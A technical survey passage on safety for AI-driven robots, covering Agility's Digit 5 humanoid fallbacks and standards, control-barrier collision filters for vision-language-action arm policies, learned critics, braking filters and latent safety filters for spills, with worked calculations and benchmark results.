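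The robot looks for people continuously. Agility describes its responses to them as "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" in an announcement quoted by Tangermann (2026) in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close*. In the company's promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Lights and sounds warn people when it is about to move. According to Koetsier, an independent safety controller backs up the person detection.

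Each response leaves a different risk. Stepping aside requires free floor space and a reasonable guess about where the person is going. Standing still keeps the robot from walking into someone, but it still has to balance, so a shove or a motor fault can make it fall. Sitting removes most of the danger of a fall because it lowers the centre of mass and rests the body on a wider base. This is the closest Digit can get to a car's minimal risk condition, but sitting down takes time, and a seated robot blocks the aisle.

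As with Cruise's car, Agility has to verify both these responses and the choice between them. A humanoid that miscalculates the position of somebody crouching behind it could sit down on them.

The person detector runs on IGX Thor, a computing module from the chipmaker NVIDIA. NVIDIA (2026) announced a safety system for robots in June, with Agility as the first company to build parts of it into a product. The module contains a "safety island", a small processor with its own power, clock and connections, physically separate from the processors that run the AI. This separation helps meet the condition that the controller must not be able to bypass the override, since a crash or bug in the walking software should not stop the safety processor.

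However, isolation does not help when a detector misses a person. The safety processor can work perfectly and still let the robot keep walking, because it has received no signal that someone is there. Agility acknowledges that such detectors need separate evidence that they work. It wants developers to measure how often the models fail, identify the causes, and keep checking after deployment for new conditions and gradual loss of accuracy.

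Sensors elsewhere in the building can help where the robot's own view is blocked. In October Agility announced a partnership with FORT Robotics, a safety-equipment company. According to *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026), FORT provides a pendant that lets a person halt a robot at once, and systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors.

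NVIDIA describes a more ambitious use of outside cameras, on autonomous forklifts. Inside a trailer, a forklift often slows to a crawl or stops because its safety sensors repeatedly trigger false interventions, treating the walls and cargo as obstacles. In NVIDIA's design, cameras watch the loading area, and when they show no people, the system temporarily mutes the forklift's own safety sensors. If a worker steps in, the system turns them back on. A second monitor checks the camera images for dimmed lights, steam, blocked lenses or lost connections, and also restores the onboard sensors when it finds a problem.

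That design lets the robot do more useful work by relying on the camera system instead of the onboard sensors. It works well if the camera system detects its own failures, but when it doesn't, the onboard sensors offer no protection. Even when a failure is detected, restoring a humanoid's onboard sensors helps only if the robot still has time to stop or sit.

Digit 5's certification was unfinished in June 2026. Agility was using an NVIDIA laboratory to inspect the robot's safety software, AI components and protection against hacking. An outside agency would then make the final decision. An accreditation body has approved the laboratory for this work, but NVIDIA also sells the computing module and has an interest in seeing it certified, so the outside agency's decision matters more than the laboratory's inspection.

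eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* reported in August that early units would reach customers in December 2026. By the September launch, Koetsier gave later dates of mid-2027 for early access and late 2027 for wider availability. Digit 5 therefore has no record yet of working among people in ordinary service.

### How far away is far enough

Robot-safety standards offer two main ways to let a machine work near people without a fence. In the first, speed and separation monitoring, the robot must keep enough distance to stop before a person can reach it. A simplified version of the rule is

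S = v_h (t_r + t_b) + v_r t_r + ½ v_r t_b + m,

where v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r the robot's speed towards the person, t_r the reaction time, t_b the braking time and m a margin for measurement error. The ½ is there because a robot that brakes evenly covers half the distance it would have covered at full speed.

Standards usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s. Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds, brakes in 0.4 seconds and needs a margin of 0.1 metres. The person covers 0.8 metres before the robot stops. The robot covers 0.1 metres while reacting and 0.2 metres while braking. With the margin, the total is 1.2 metres.

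The rule's advantage over the monitors in the driverless-car case is that it doesn't need to predict what the person intends, because it assumes that they are walking straight at the robot. The resulting distance depends heavily on the braking time, though, and a biped has trouble braking quickly. To lose 1 m/s in 0.4 seconds, it must decelerate at 2.5 m/s². With its centre of mass at 0.9 metres, it needs to push against the floor about 23 centimetres ahead of that centre, which usually means taking a well-placed step first. The table shows how the distance changes under different assumptions, with the reaction time and margin as before.

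| Robot's speed | What it does | Distance required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | Stops in 0.4 s | 1.2 m |
| 1 m/s | Stops in 0.8 s, after an extra step | 2.0 m |
| 1 m/s | Stops in 0.4 s, then takes 1 s to sit | 2.8 m |
| 0.5 m/s | Stops in 0.4 s | 1.05 m |
| 0.5 m/s | Stops in 0.2 s | 0.7 m |

The one second for sitting is an invented figure, but any realistic time adds a lot to the distance the robot needs, because the person keeps walking at 1.6 metres per second. This is a problem at blind corners, where a robot that first sees somebody two metres away has time to stop but not to finish sitting down. Cameras on the warehouse ceiling would warn it earlier.

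The 1.2 metres is long enough for a machine that stays where it stops, but a robot 1.8 metres tall can fall on a person standing that far away. To cover that case, a designer has to add the robot's reach in a fall or show that a fall during or after the stop is very unlikely.

These distances are an inconvenience in a warehouse with wide aisles, but they rule out most of the work in a kitchen. Facing counters are often about 1.2 metres apart, so a robot at one counter would have to stop whenever somebody used the other. It would rightly stop when a child ran in, but it would also stop when somebody came to fetch a glass, which is usually unnecessary. Measuring the person's actual speed helps a little, since the formula gives 0.4 metres for someone standing still, but people in kitchens turn round and reach for things without warning. If the robot responds by sitting on the floor, it becomes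 a 129 kg obstacle, possibly behind somebody carrying a pan of boiling water.

Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, made a more basic objection to this approach in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025). She argued that wheeled warehouse robots stay safe by avoiding everything, whereas the whole value of a humanoid is that it touches things. A safety rule that forbids contact has to distinguish the box the robot should pick up from a person's hand resting on that box.

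### Contact that is allowed

The second approach permits contact but limits its force. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, sets limits for each body part, based largely on when pressure starts to hurt. For the chest, it allows 140 newtons of steady pressing and 280 newtons in a brief impact. It models the chest as a spring with a stiffness k of 25 newtons per millimetre, so an impact force F of 280 newtons corresponds to an energy of F²/(2k), or about 1.6 joules.

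Digit 5's fall would release roughly 700 times as much energy. Only part of it would reach a person underneath, but no plausible amount of padding would make up the difference. The limits can govern how a humanoid moves its arms, but they cannot make its falls acceptable, so a separate argument is needed that it will not fall on anyone.

Even a walking robot would have trouble staying within these limits. If a 129 kg robot walks into somebody's chest, the peak force is about 874 newtons for each metre per second of speed, using the specification's figure of 40 kg for the part of the body that recoils. The robot would have to move at 0.32 m/s or less to stay under 280 newtons. This calculation treats the robot as a single rigid body that doesn't brake, so a real one with soft covers and yielding joints could go somewhat faster.

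China's 2026 humanoid standards recommend a speed limit of 0.5 m/s near people. By the same estimate, a collision at that speed would produce about 440 newtons, well above the force limit for the chest. The speed limit is still useful because it lets the robot stop in a shorter distance and gives people more time to get out of the way. It should work best alongside a monitor that keeps the robot from reaching people. It doesn't reduce the energy of a fall from standing. The recommendation could apply widely, since China has 95 percent of the humanoid market, according to the headline of another article by Koetsier.

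Neither approach suits a robot that has to lift or dress somebody. The distance rule forbids the task, and the contact limits forbid much of it. A 70 kg person weighs about 690 newtons, but the specification allows a steady force of only 210 newtons on the back and 220 on the thighs, so a robot with one arm under each could support at most 430 newtons. The limits are meant for accidental contact, and a nurse or a well-designed hoist routinely exceeds them without hurting anyone.

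Dressing someone takes much less force, but limiting force isn't enough to make it safe. An arm can catch in a sleeve at an awkward angle, and a gentle pull in the wrong direction may then injure a frail shoulder. Stopping may leave the person stuck, and backing away may pull harder on the arm. If the robot is lifting somebody, letting go drops them. The failure set therefore has to account for the person's joint positions, how well their weight is supported and perhaps their medical condition. The fallback has to finish part of the task, for example by lowering the person onto the bed. Other household hazards are even harder to specify because they depend on what objects are for.

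Agility does not claim to have solved this. Wise distinguishes collaborative safety, where a person and a robot can touch the same object at the same time, from cooperative safety, where they can be in the same place but do not touch the same things. Digit 5 aims for cooperative safety, which Agility describes as working in the same space as people "at a safe distance", but care work needs at least collaborative safety.

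### Standards that are still being written

Existing standards for industrial robots do not cover humanoids, according to Wise. ISO 25785-1 should fill the gap; it will set requirements for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. The leaders of the American delegation come from Agility, Boston Dynamics and the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade body. The two companies know more than anyone about how such robots fail, but they also gain from requirements that their own robots can meet.

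Customers may receive Digit 5 one or two years before an international standard for robots of its kind is finished. In July 2025, after the proposal's first acceptance, Automation World reported that the standard would likely be completed within four years, so it could come as late as 2029. Around mid-2026, Agility said experts were still building it.

Until then, certifiers can use general standards such as ISO 13849 and IEC 61508, which cover how reliably a safety function works. With these, they can establish that the command to sit down will almost always get through, but not how far a person should be from a walking biped or how often it may fall. A new European Machinery Regulation is due to replace the present directive in early 2027. Agility expects to need much more evidence for shops and homes than for factories, where it can make and check assumptions about the people present.

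### Whether to stand near a walking robot

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot-vacuum company iRobot, is the best-known sceptic. His September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, advises people to stay at least three metres from any full-size walking robot. One reason is that when such a robot starts to tip, its software drives the legs hard to recover, and if the recovery fails, the fast-moving legs can hit somebody. Another is that larger robots fall with much more energy. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much, and its centre of mass falls twice as far, so the fall releases sixteen times the energy. Small humanoids that fall harmlessly at trade shows are therefore poor evidence that large ones are safe. Brooks expects that nobody will certify two-legged robots for spaces shared with people until somebody builds a much safer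 kind.

His three metres is a rule of thumb, but it fits the figures above. A robot can fall 1.8 metres in any direction, and a person walks 0.8 metres closer before the robot reacts and stops. Adding a margin of 0.1 metres gives 2.7 metres.

Agility's chief executive takes the opposite view. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, the executive says that a humanoid approaching somebody in an aisle must first recognize that it is facing a human and not a stone pillar, then power off parts of itself so that it cannot endanger them. The executive says of the problem as a whole that "we have solved it", but made this claim before the robot was released, and certification work continued afterwards.

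Agility and Brooks disagree less than it seems, since both want people to keep their distance from an upright, walking robot. Agility thinks the robot can maintain that distance itself by moving away or sitting down, which would make the fence unnecessary. Brooks's objection still applies before the robot has done either, and when a fault occurs without warning.

How much those moments matter depends on how often the robot falls. Suppose, for illustration, that a humanoid falls once in 1,000 hours. A fleet of 500 working 20 hours a day would have ten falls daily. If somebody were within reach one percent of the time, a robot would fall towards or beside a person about once every ten days. If the robots managed to sit down first in nine out of ten of those encounters, that would become once every hundred days, even though they walked no better. The remaining risk could still be too high, and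 finding out requires counting falls per hour of walking, including falls behind barriers with nobody nearby.

Another option is to replace the legs with wheels. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels. A robot with a wide, heavy wheeled base stays upright when it loses power, so its designers can again use cutting power as the fallback. However, it can't climb stairs or reach some of the places a person can step.

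## Collision filters on general robot policies

A robot arm bolted to a table doesn't fall over when it stops, so it avoids the humanoid's main problem. Its difficulty is identifying what it must not touch. A vision-language-action policy follows an instruction such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet" using what it learned by imitating human demonstrations. It has no explicit map of free space, so the arm will often hit a milk carton left in its way.

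Several research groups have tried to fix this without retraining the policy by putting a safety filter between the policy and the arm. The filter changes a command only when it would bring the arm too close to an obstacle. Nearly all of the groups test their filters on π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence.

### From a camera image to a forbidden shape

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents its system, AEGIS, as the first to put this kind of filter on a vision-language-action policy. AEGIS prepares for a task in four steps.

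1. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, receives the instruction and an image of the scene. It names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton".
2. An object detector finds that object in the image and draws a box round it.
3. Two depth cameras supply the three-dimensional position of each point inside the box. The software discards the 20 percent of points farthest from the centre as probable errors and keeps the largest cluster of the rest.
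4. It fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the remaining points. Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, encloses the gripper.

The failure set is now every position in which the two ellipsoids overlap. The first step is needed because geometry alone doesn't determine that the robot should avoid the carton and pick up the bowl, and a filter that kept the arm away from both would make the task impossible.

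### The smallest safe correction

Let h be the distance between the two ellipsoids, so that h is positive while they are apart and zero when they touch. At every step the filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The gap may shrink, but only at a speed proportional to its size. At h = 0 the right-hand side is zero, so the gap can't shrink any further, and an arm that starts outside the obstacle stays outside. If some available command satisfies the condition in every state where h ≥ 0, then h is a control barrier function, and those states all belong to the safe set.

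Many commands may satisfy the condition, so the filter picks the one closest to what the policy wanted:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² over all commands u that satisfy dh/dt ≥ −αh.

If the policy's command meets the safety condition, the filter passes it through unchanged. The problem is easy to solve because dh/dt depends linearly on the command. Solving it takes 0.356 milliseconds in AEGIS, less than 2 percent of each control cycle.

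Hu and colleagues' simulation settings give a one-dimensional example. A command u moves the gripper at 0.2u metres per second, and α is 10. If the gripper is heading straight for an obstacle, dh/dt = −0.2u and the condition becomes u ≤ 50h. If the policy keeps commanding u = 1, its command meets the condition only while h ≥ 0.02.

| Gap | Largest command allowed | Command carried out | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
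| 10 cm | 5 | 1 | 20 cm/s |
| 2 cm | 1 | 1 | 20 cm/s |
| 1 cm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 cm/s |
| 0.5 cm | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 cm/s |

The filter acts only once the gap is below 2 centimetres. At 20 commands a second, each step after that covers half the remaining distance, so the gripper keeps getting closer but never makes contact.

The choice of α matters because the proof assumes continuous time, but the robot is controlled in discrete steps. With α = 30, the filter would start to slow the gripper only when it was 0.67 centimetres from the obstacle. One uncorrected command moves the gripper one centimetre, so it could hit the obstacle before the filter slowed it.

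The example also ignores inertia, which was the rover's problem, by assuming that the gripper can change speed instantly. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) make the same simplification for their filter in *VLPSA* and point out that the guarantee extends to a real arm only if its motors follow the commanded speed closely enough. That assumption is reasonable for a slow arm with strong motors, but less so for a fast arm with a heavy load.

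### What the proof leaves to the cameras

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not collide with the obstacle if each ellipsoid fully encloses what it represents and the two ellipsoids start apart. The proof assumes that the vision-language model named the right object, that the detector found it, and that the depth points covered all of it. Neural networks do the naming and detection, and nobody has proved that they do this correctly. Most of the collisions that remained in the experiments occurred because the software picked the wrong object, put it in the wrong place, or discarded so many depth points that the ellipsoid was too small. Others involved parts of the arm that had no ellipsoid.

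In the example above, suppose the fitted ellipsoid is 2 centimetres farther away than the real carton. When the gripper touches the carton, the computed gap is still 2 centimetres, and the filter allows full speed. Errors of this size are normal. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) reports a median error of 20.8 millimetres in the position of the ellipsoid's centre, using a similar sequence of steps. The effect on average is milder than in the example, because not every error points in the dangerous direction and an enclosing ellipsoid usually leaves some slack. In the same paper, shifting the ellipsoid by 25 millimetres left 92 percent of the filter's benefit, and a 50-millimetre shift left 73 percent.

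### Results on SafeLIBERO

LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tasks for robot arms in which objects rarely get in the way. Hu and colleagues created the SafeLIBERO benchmark by adding everyday objects as obstacles to 16 of these tasks. Each task has two versions, one with obstacles beside the target and one with obstacles directly in the arm's path. Each version has 50 random layouts, for a total of 1,600 episodes.

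AEGIS raised the share of π0.5's collision-free episodes from 17.1 to 68.9 percent. Task success also rose, from 57.8 to 67.5 percent, because an arm that knocks things over often blocks its own way to the target. Success fell only on the suite of long tasks, from 54.3 to 46.3 percent. Hu and colleagues also ran AEGIS on a real arm, but they report those results in a video, without counts.

The results behind these averages vary widely. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) lists AEGIS's results for individual scenarios. In the suite that varies the target object, AEGIS avoided collisions in every episode of two scenarios but in only 32 percent of episodes in another. The 32 percent and one of the perfect scores came from the same task with the obstacle in different places.

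AEGIS locates the obstacle once, at the start, so it can't protect an object that moves. Running the vision-language model continuously would be too slow. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, found a faster source of information inside the policy. A transformer such as π0.5 contains many attention heads, which determine which parts of the input influence a calculation. One of them reliably focuses on the object the arm is about to approach. Their filter reads this head at every step, exempts that object, and treats everything else as an obstacle. If no object stands out clearly, it exempts nothing. A tracker updates the positions, and the whole filter takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available.

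For comparison, Park and colleagues built a filter that got the obstacle's true position from the simulator at the start and never updated it. This filter did slightly better than the attention-guided one when obstacles were stationary. When the obstacle moved during the episode, collisions occurred in 71 percent of episodes with this filter, 76 percent with no filter, and 27 percent with the attention-guided filter.

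However, because the monitor uses the policy's own attention, it can fail together with the controller it is supposed to check. If the policy misunderstands the instruction and reaches for a wine glass instead of the bowl, the same attention head will probably exempt the glass from the collision filter. This isn't deliberate evasion, but it weakens the separation that the fifth condition requires.

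The filters described so far guard only the gripper, but the forearm can also hit objects. Agarwal and Raghunathan placed five ellipsoids along the gripper, wrist and forearm, and followed a moving obstacle by tracking small patches of the camera image. With stationary obstacles and the same perception, using all five ellipsoids instead of guarding only the gripper reduced the share of episodes with collisions from 31.3 to 25.2 percent. Collisions still occurred in 14.4 percent of episodes when the filter was given the obstacle's exact shape and position, so perception errors don't explain all of them. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoid, and the filter only approximates how the links will move.

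The averages conceal one kind of error. In 6 of 624 episodes, the vision-language model produced a plausible but wrong phrase, so the filter guarded the wrong object. In such cases, the barrier calculation can be correct and still leave the real hazard unguarded.

Wilkinson and colleagues went further and covered the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Their filter divides the workspace into small cubes and marks the occupied ones using depth sensors, rather than fitting an ellipsoid to one named object. It then solves Poisson's equation, a standard equation in physics, to get a smooth function that is zero on the obstacles' surfaces and positive in the free space between them. This function serves as h for hundreds of points spread over the arm. When the gripper picks something up, the software adds points around the object.

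To run fast enough, the filter uses 3-centimetre cubes for the whole workspace and 1-centimetre cubes near the task. Each update takes 8.5 milliseconds, compared with 262 milliseconds if the small cubes were used everywhere. On SafeLIBERO, the filter raised the share of episodes without a collision from 23.1 to 91.2 percent. Without the points around the held object, the share reached only 76.7 percent.

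The table gives the results with and without each filter. Park and colleagues' figures are averages over their four task suites. The groups count collisions differently, so it's safer to compare the numbers within a row than between rows.

| Filter | Obstacles | Collisions, without → with | Task success, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Stationary | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
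| Park and colleagues | Stationary | 82.3% → 27.4% | 56.4% → 69.3% |
| Park and colleagues | Moving | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Stationary | 83.4% → 27.0% | 60.0% → 60.3% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Moving | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Stationary | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |

These are large improvements, and average task success fell little or not at all. The scenes are built to cause collisions, so the rates are a poor guide to how often an arm would hit something in ordinary work. The collisions that remain also tend to be gentler. Agarwal and Raghunathan count any disturbance of more than a millimetre as a collision, and in their stationary scenes the median disturbance fell from 148 to 33 millimetres. Still, a filter that fails in a quarter of the cases it was built for is far less reliable than engineers expect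 an emergency stop to be.

Fewer collisions also don't necessarily mean more tasks completed safely. When Wilkinson and colleagues re-ran AEGIS under their own rules, it had three times as many collisions as their filter. But the share of episodes that succeeded without a collision was about the same, at 54.4 percent for AEGIS and 52.1 percent for theirs. Most of the successes lost with the stricter filter had involved a collision. That tradeoff is right near a person or a glass vase, but perhaps not near a cardboard box.

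Tests on real arms also provide some evidence. Agarwal and Raghunathan tested a small physical arm, which touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it. Wilkinson and colleagues had an arm move a banana into a bowl twice while a person and a ball kept entering its workspace, and h stayed positive throughout.

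### Safe but lost

In the one-dimensional example, the policy keeps commanding u = 1 while the filter holds the gripper just short of the obstacle. Nothing gets damaged, but the task never finishes. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of choosing the safe command closest to the policy's, since that command may not advance the task. It proposes keeping the barrier condition as a hard constraint and adding a preference for commands that follow a route around the obstacle and back to the task.

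When the filter pushes the arm off its path, the policy may also face a situation that was missing from the demonstrations it was trained on. Hu and colleagues noticed that AEGIS can push the gripper into positions that were rare in the training data, such as unusual heights, where the policy may behave erratically and fail to return to the target. Neural Simplex had a similar problem because a controller that never trains on its own errors can't recover from them.

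Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured how much this matters on a real arm. The tasks were putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer, and an obstacle blocked the direct path in every episode. They trained two policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on 200 demonstrations per task. In the ordinary training set, the human demonstrator always took the direct path. In the varied set, 150 of the 200 demonstrations took other routes. One version of the varied set used curved or sideways paths with no obstacles present, and the other used paths over or around real obstacles. The collision filter came from AEGIS.

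| π0.5, share of 20 episodes | Sponge: no collision | Sponge: success | Drawer: no collision | Drawer: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no filter | 0% | 30% | 0% | 45% |
| Ordinary training, filter | 100% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Varied paths, filter | 100% | 65% | 100% | 75% |
| Paths round obstacles, filter | 100% | 75% | 100% | 90% |

The filter alone made π0.5 safe, but the policy then rarely completed its tasks. Training on varied demonstrations restored its performance, and even varied demonstrations recorded without a blocking obstacle helped a great deal. With the filter, GR00T N1.5 did better than π0.5 after ordinary training, succeeding in 40 percent of episodes, and varied demonstrations improved its performance further. Each training set had the same number of demonstrations, so the gains came from their variety.

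Huang and colleagues tested whether a policy trained this way still needs a filter by removing the filter on the sponge task. The share of episodes without a collision fell from 100 percent to 80 percent for the varied paths and 65 percent for the paths round obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, it fell to 50 and 35 percent, respectively.

The perfect safety scores look much better than those on SafeLIBERO, although the filter is the same. These scenes usually had one obstacle, clearly visible to the cameras and placed where the gripper was most likely to hit it. The proof's assumptions probably held much more often here than in the simulated clutter. The main comparison included 240 filtered episodes across both policies, all without a collision, which puts the collision rate with the filter in such scenes below about 1.2 percent with 95 percent confidence.

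### Detecting danger and choosing an action

A barrier filter contains a formula that relates every possible command to the size of the gap between the robot and an obstacle, so it can compute a safer command as well as reject a dangerous one. Many other safety monitors have no such formula. They are learned models that score how dangerous a proposed action is in a given situation. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested whether such a score is good enough to pick an alternative action.

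The method relies on policies like π0.5 being partly random. Sampling the same policy 16 times gives 16 slightly different plans for the next half-second, and a filter could carry out whichever one looks safest. Bolla first did this with a perfect predictor, running the plans in an exact copy of the simulation. An episode counted as unsafe if the robot pushed another object by more than 5 millimetres, pressed too hard, hit itself, or tilted what it was carrying too far. On one suite of LIBERO tasks, the share of safe episodes rose from 70.5 to 94 percent.

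Bolla then replaced the simulator with learned critics. They detected dangerous situations well, scoring up to 0.864 on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing would score 0.5. But when the critics ranked the 16 plans available at a single moment, they scored between 0.551 and 0.560.

Both results can hold because most of the danger comes from the situation. For example, 14 of 16 plans might be dangerous when the gripper is next to a glass, but only one of 16 when the table is empty. A critic that gives every plan at the glass the same high score and every plan at the empty table the same low score can't distinguish safe plans from dangerous ones in either situation, yet its overall AUROC is 0.91. Bolla's experiments included a critic like this, which was given the situation but not the proposed action,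 and it also scored 0.864.

The training data may explain part of this, since only 1,641 of its 46,202 moments had both safe and dangerous plans, and all came from one policy. A critic trained on many more such examples might do better. Learned models that predict object movement or whole future video frames also ranked the plans close to chance. So high accuracy at detecting danger does not show that a monitor can select a safe action.

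Even the simulator-based filter needed very accurate object positions. When these were off by a median of 3.18 millimetres, the filter lost 70 percent of its benefit on one suite and 34 percent on another. Barrier filters tolerate larger errors because they only have to keep the arm at a distance, whereas this filter has to predict whether a light touch will move a cup by 5 millimetres.

In 43 percent of the cases where π0.5's first plan was dangerous, none of 64 alternatives was safe either. Bolla therefore added two fallbacks: lifting the gripper by about 2 centimetres, or lifting it while moving away from the nearest object. Trying only these two movements whenever the first plan looked dangerous, without ranking other plans, gave a safety rate within 0.8 percentage points of the full filter's on one suite and within 3.5 on the other. This is close to the original Simplex idea of keeping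 one simple manoeuvre in reserve. However, it still relied on the exact simulator to check the manoeuvre, which took several seconds when the robot had only a quarter of a second.

### Which of these filters has a verified fallback

If nothing else is moving, a barrier filter can fall back on stopping the arm, which keeps the gap constant and satisfies the condition. This fallback can fail when an obstacle approaches. In the earlier example, an obstacle moving towards the gripper at v metres per second changes the condition to u ≤ 50h − 5v. If v is 0.5 and commands range from −1 to 1, no command satisfies the condition once the gap is below 3 centimetres. The gripper can retreat at only 0.2 metres per second, so it can't escape by backing straight away.

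The filters handle this case differently, and none has a verified solution. Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop, which leaves the arm in the path of an approaching obstacle. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter carries out the policy's original command and records that it did so. They say that it has no certified fallback and that its results with moving obstacles are empirical. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the arm may be too slow to avoid a fast obstacle. Huang and colleagues took their filter from AEGIS, which was designed for stationary obstacles.

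*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for learned policies that does have a verified fallback, but it works on a different principle. It only slows the arm down and never steers it off the policy's path. Up to a thousand times a second, the software takes the next small piece of the planned path and adds a braking movement along the same path. It then computes every position that the arm and a nearby person could reach before the arm stops, allowing for the person's top speed, sensor delays and measurement errors. If the two regions don't overlap, the arm carries out the next piece. Otherwise it follows the last braking movement that passed the check. The proof uses the same induction as the one for Black-Box Simplex, because the software always has a checked way of stopping in memory.

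Braking also keeps the policy out of unfamiliar situations, since the slowed arm stays on the policy's planned path. In one experiment, a real arm sorted blocks while a person reached for others on the same table. The arm succeeded in 80 percent of attempts with the braking filter, but in only 43 percent with a barrier filter, which kept pushing it into positions unfamiliar to the policy. Römer and colleagues also tested taking blocks from a moving hand and feeding, where gentle contact is allowed. The counted feeding trials used a printed face. Across all the tasks, the unfiltered policies broke the safety limits in every attempt. With the braking filter, there were no violations and the success rate was practically the same.

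The guarantee still depends on the cameras, because it assumes that the software locates the person to within a fixed error. If the tracker misses a hand, the filter has no region to check for it. Braking also works best when the obstacle will eventually move away. The arm can continue once a person withdraws their hand, but if it stops in front of a milk carton, it will wait until somebody moves the carton. Römer and colleagues leave replanning around such obstacles to future work.

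## Learned safe sets for spills and breakage

The collision filters for robot arms all depend on the distance between the arm and something it should not touch, but spilling has no such distance to measure. When a robot lifts an open bag of sweets, whether they spill depends on where it grips the bag, how fast it pulls, how stiff the plastic is and how the sweets lie inside. Nobody has an equation that uses these factors to separate safe lifts from spills.

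People can easily recognize a spill in a photograph, though. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) used this to build a filter from labelled images. The filter also has to learn when it is too late to prevent a spill, because a robot that has already yanked the closed end of the bag upwards may be unable to stop the failure, like the rover too close to the wall.

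### From labelled images to a safe set

Nakamura and colleagues build their latent safety filter in five steps.

1. They record camera images and robot actions, and train a world model on them, which is a learned model that predicts what will follow from an action. One part, the encoder, compresses the images into a list of numbers called the latent state, z. Another part predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action.
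2. Somebody labels the recorded images as showing a failure or not.
3. A small neural network, the failure classifier, learns from the labels to compute a number ℓ(z), which should be positive for safe states and negative for failures. The failure set is every z with ℓ(z) below zero.
4. A reinforcement-learning program practises avoiding failures inside the world model, so it spills no real sweets. It learns a value function V(z) and a policy that picks the action with the best value.
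5. In operation, the world model predicts where each proposed action would lead. If V is above a small threshold there, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the learned policy takes over.

The value function is the one from the rover example, written one step at a time:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) },

where z′ is the latent state that follows the action. Suppose a robot holds the bag upright, with ℓ = 0.8. It can lower the bag to the table, where V = 1, or yank it into a tilted state. In the tilted state ℓ is still 0.5, because nothing has fallen out yet, but every action from there leads to a spill with V = −1. So V is −1 in the tilted state and 0.8 in the upright one, and the filter blocks the yank.

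This one calculation produces both the monitor and the fallback, and neither needs a demonstration of how to recover. But V no longer has a physical unit, so designers can't turn a known sensor error directly into a safety margin, as they could with the jet's height reading. Nobody can predict how large an error in V an unfamiliar bag will cause. Nakamura and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on the real arm.

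### Cars, blocks and Skittles

The first test was a simulated car steering around an obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The latent filter received images and the car's heading. A comparison filter used the same learning method but received the car's true position, its equations of motion and the exact failure set. The latent filter scored 0.984 and the comparison filter 0.987 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1. From 250 starting states in which a crash was avoidable, the latent filter's fallback avoided it in 240 cases and the comparison filter's in 246.

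So working from images reduced the filter's performance very little here, but the training data contained 2,000 drives with random steering, which covered nearly everything the car could do. When Nakamura and colleagues removed right turns from the data, the filter wrongly classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

The second simulation was closer to housework. A robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks, so a collision filter would not have worked. In one recorded failure, the classifier flagged only the last of 28 steps, when the red blocks had fallen, but the value function turned negative at step 14, as they started to tip.

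The table gives results from 50 runs of each method. The risk-based filter used the same world model and classifier but learned the probability of a future failure instead of V.

| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk-based, 10% threshold | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk-based, 5% threshold | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

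The latent filter did best, although a drop from 18 failures to 10 could still be partly luck.

For the real arm, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 attempts with an open bag of Skittles. The arm moved at random in 1,000 attempts, lifted the bag without spilling in 150, and spilled Skittles in 150. They labelled the images by hand. When a human operator tried to pull the closed end of the bag up sharply, the filter overrode the movement. It only slowed side-to-side movements, and it did not intervene when the operator gripped the bag by its open end.

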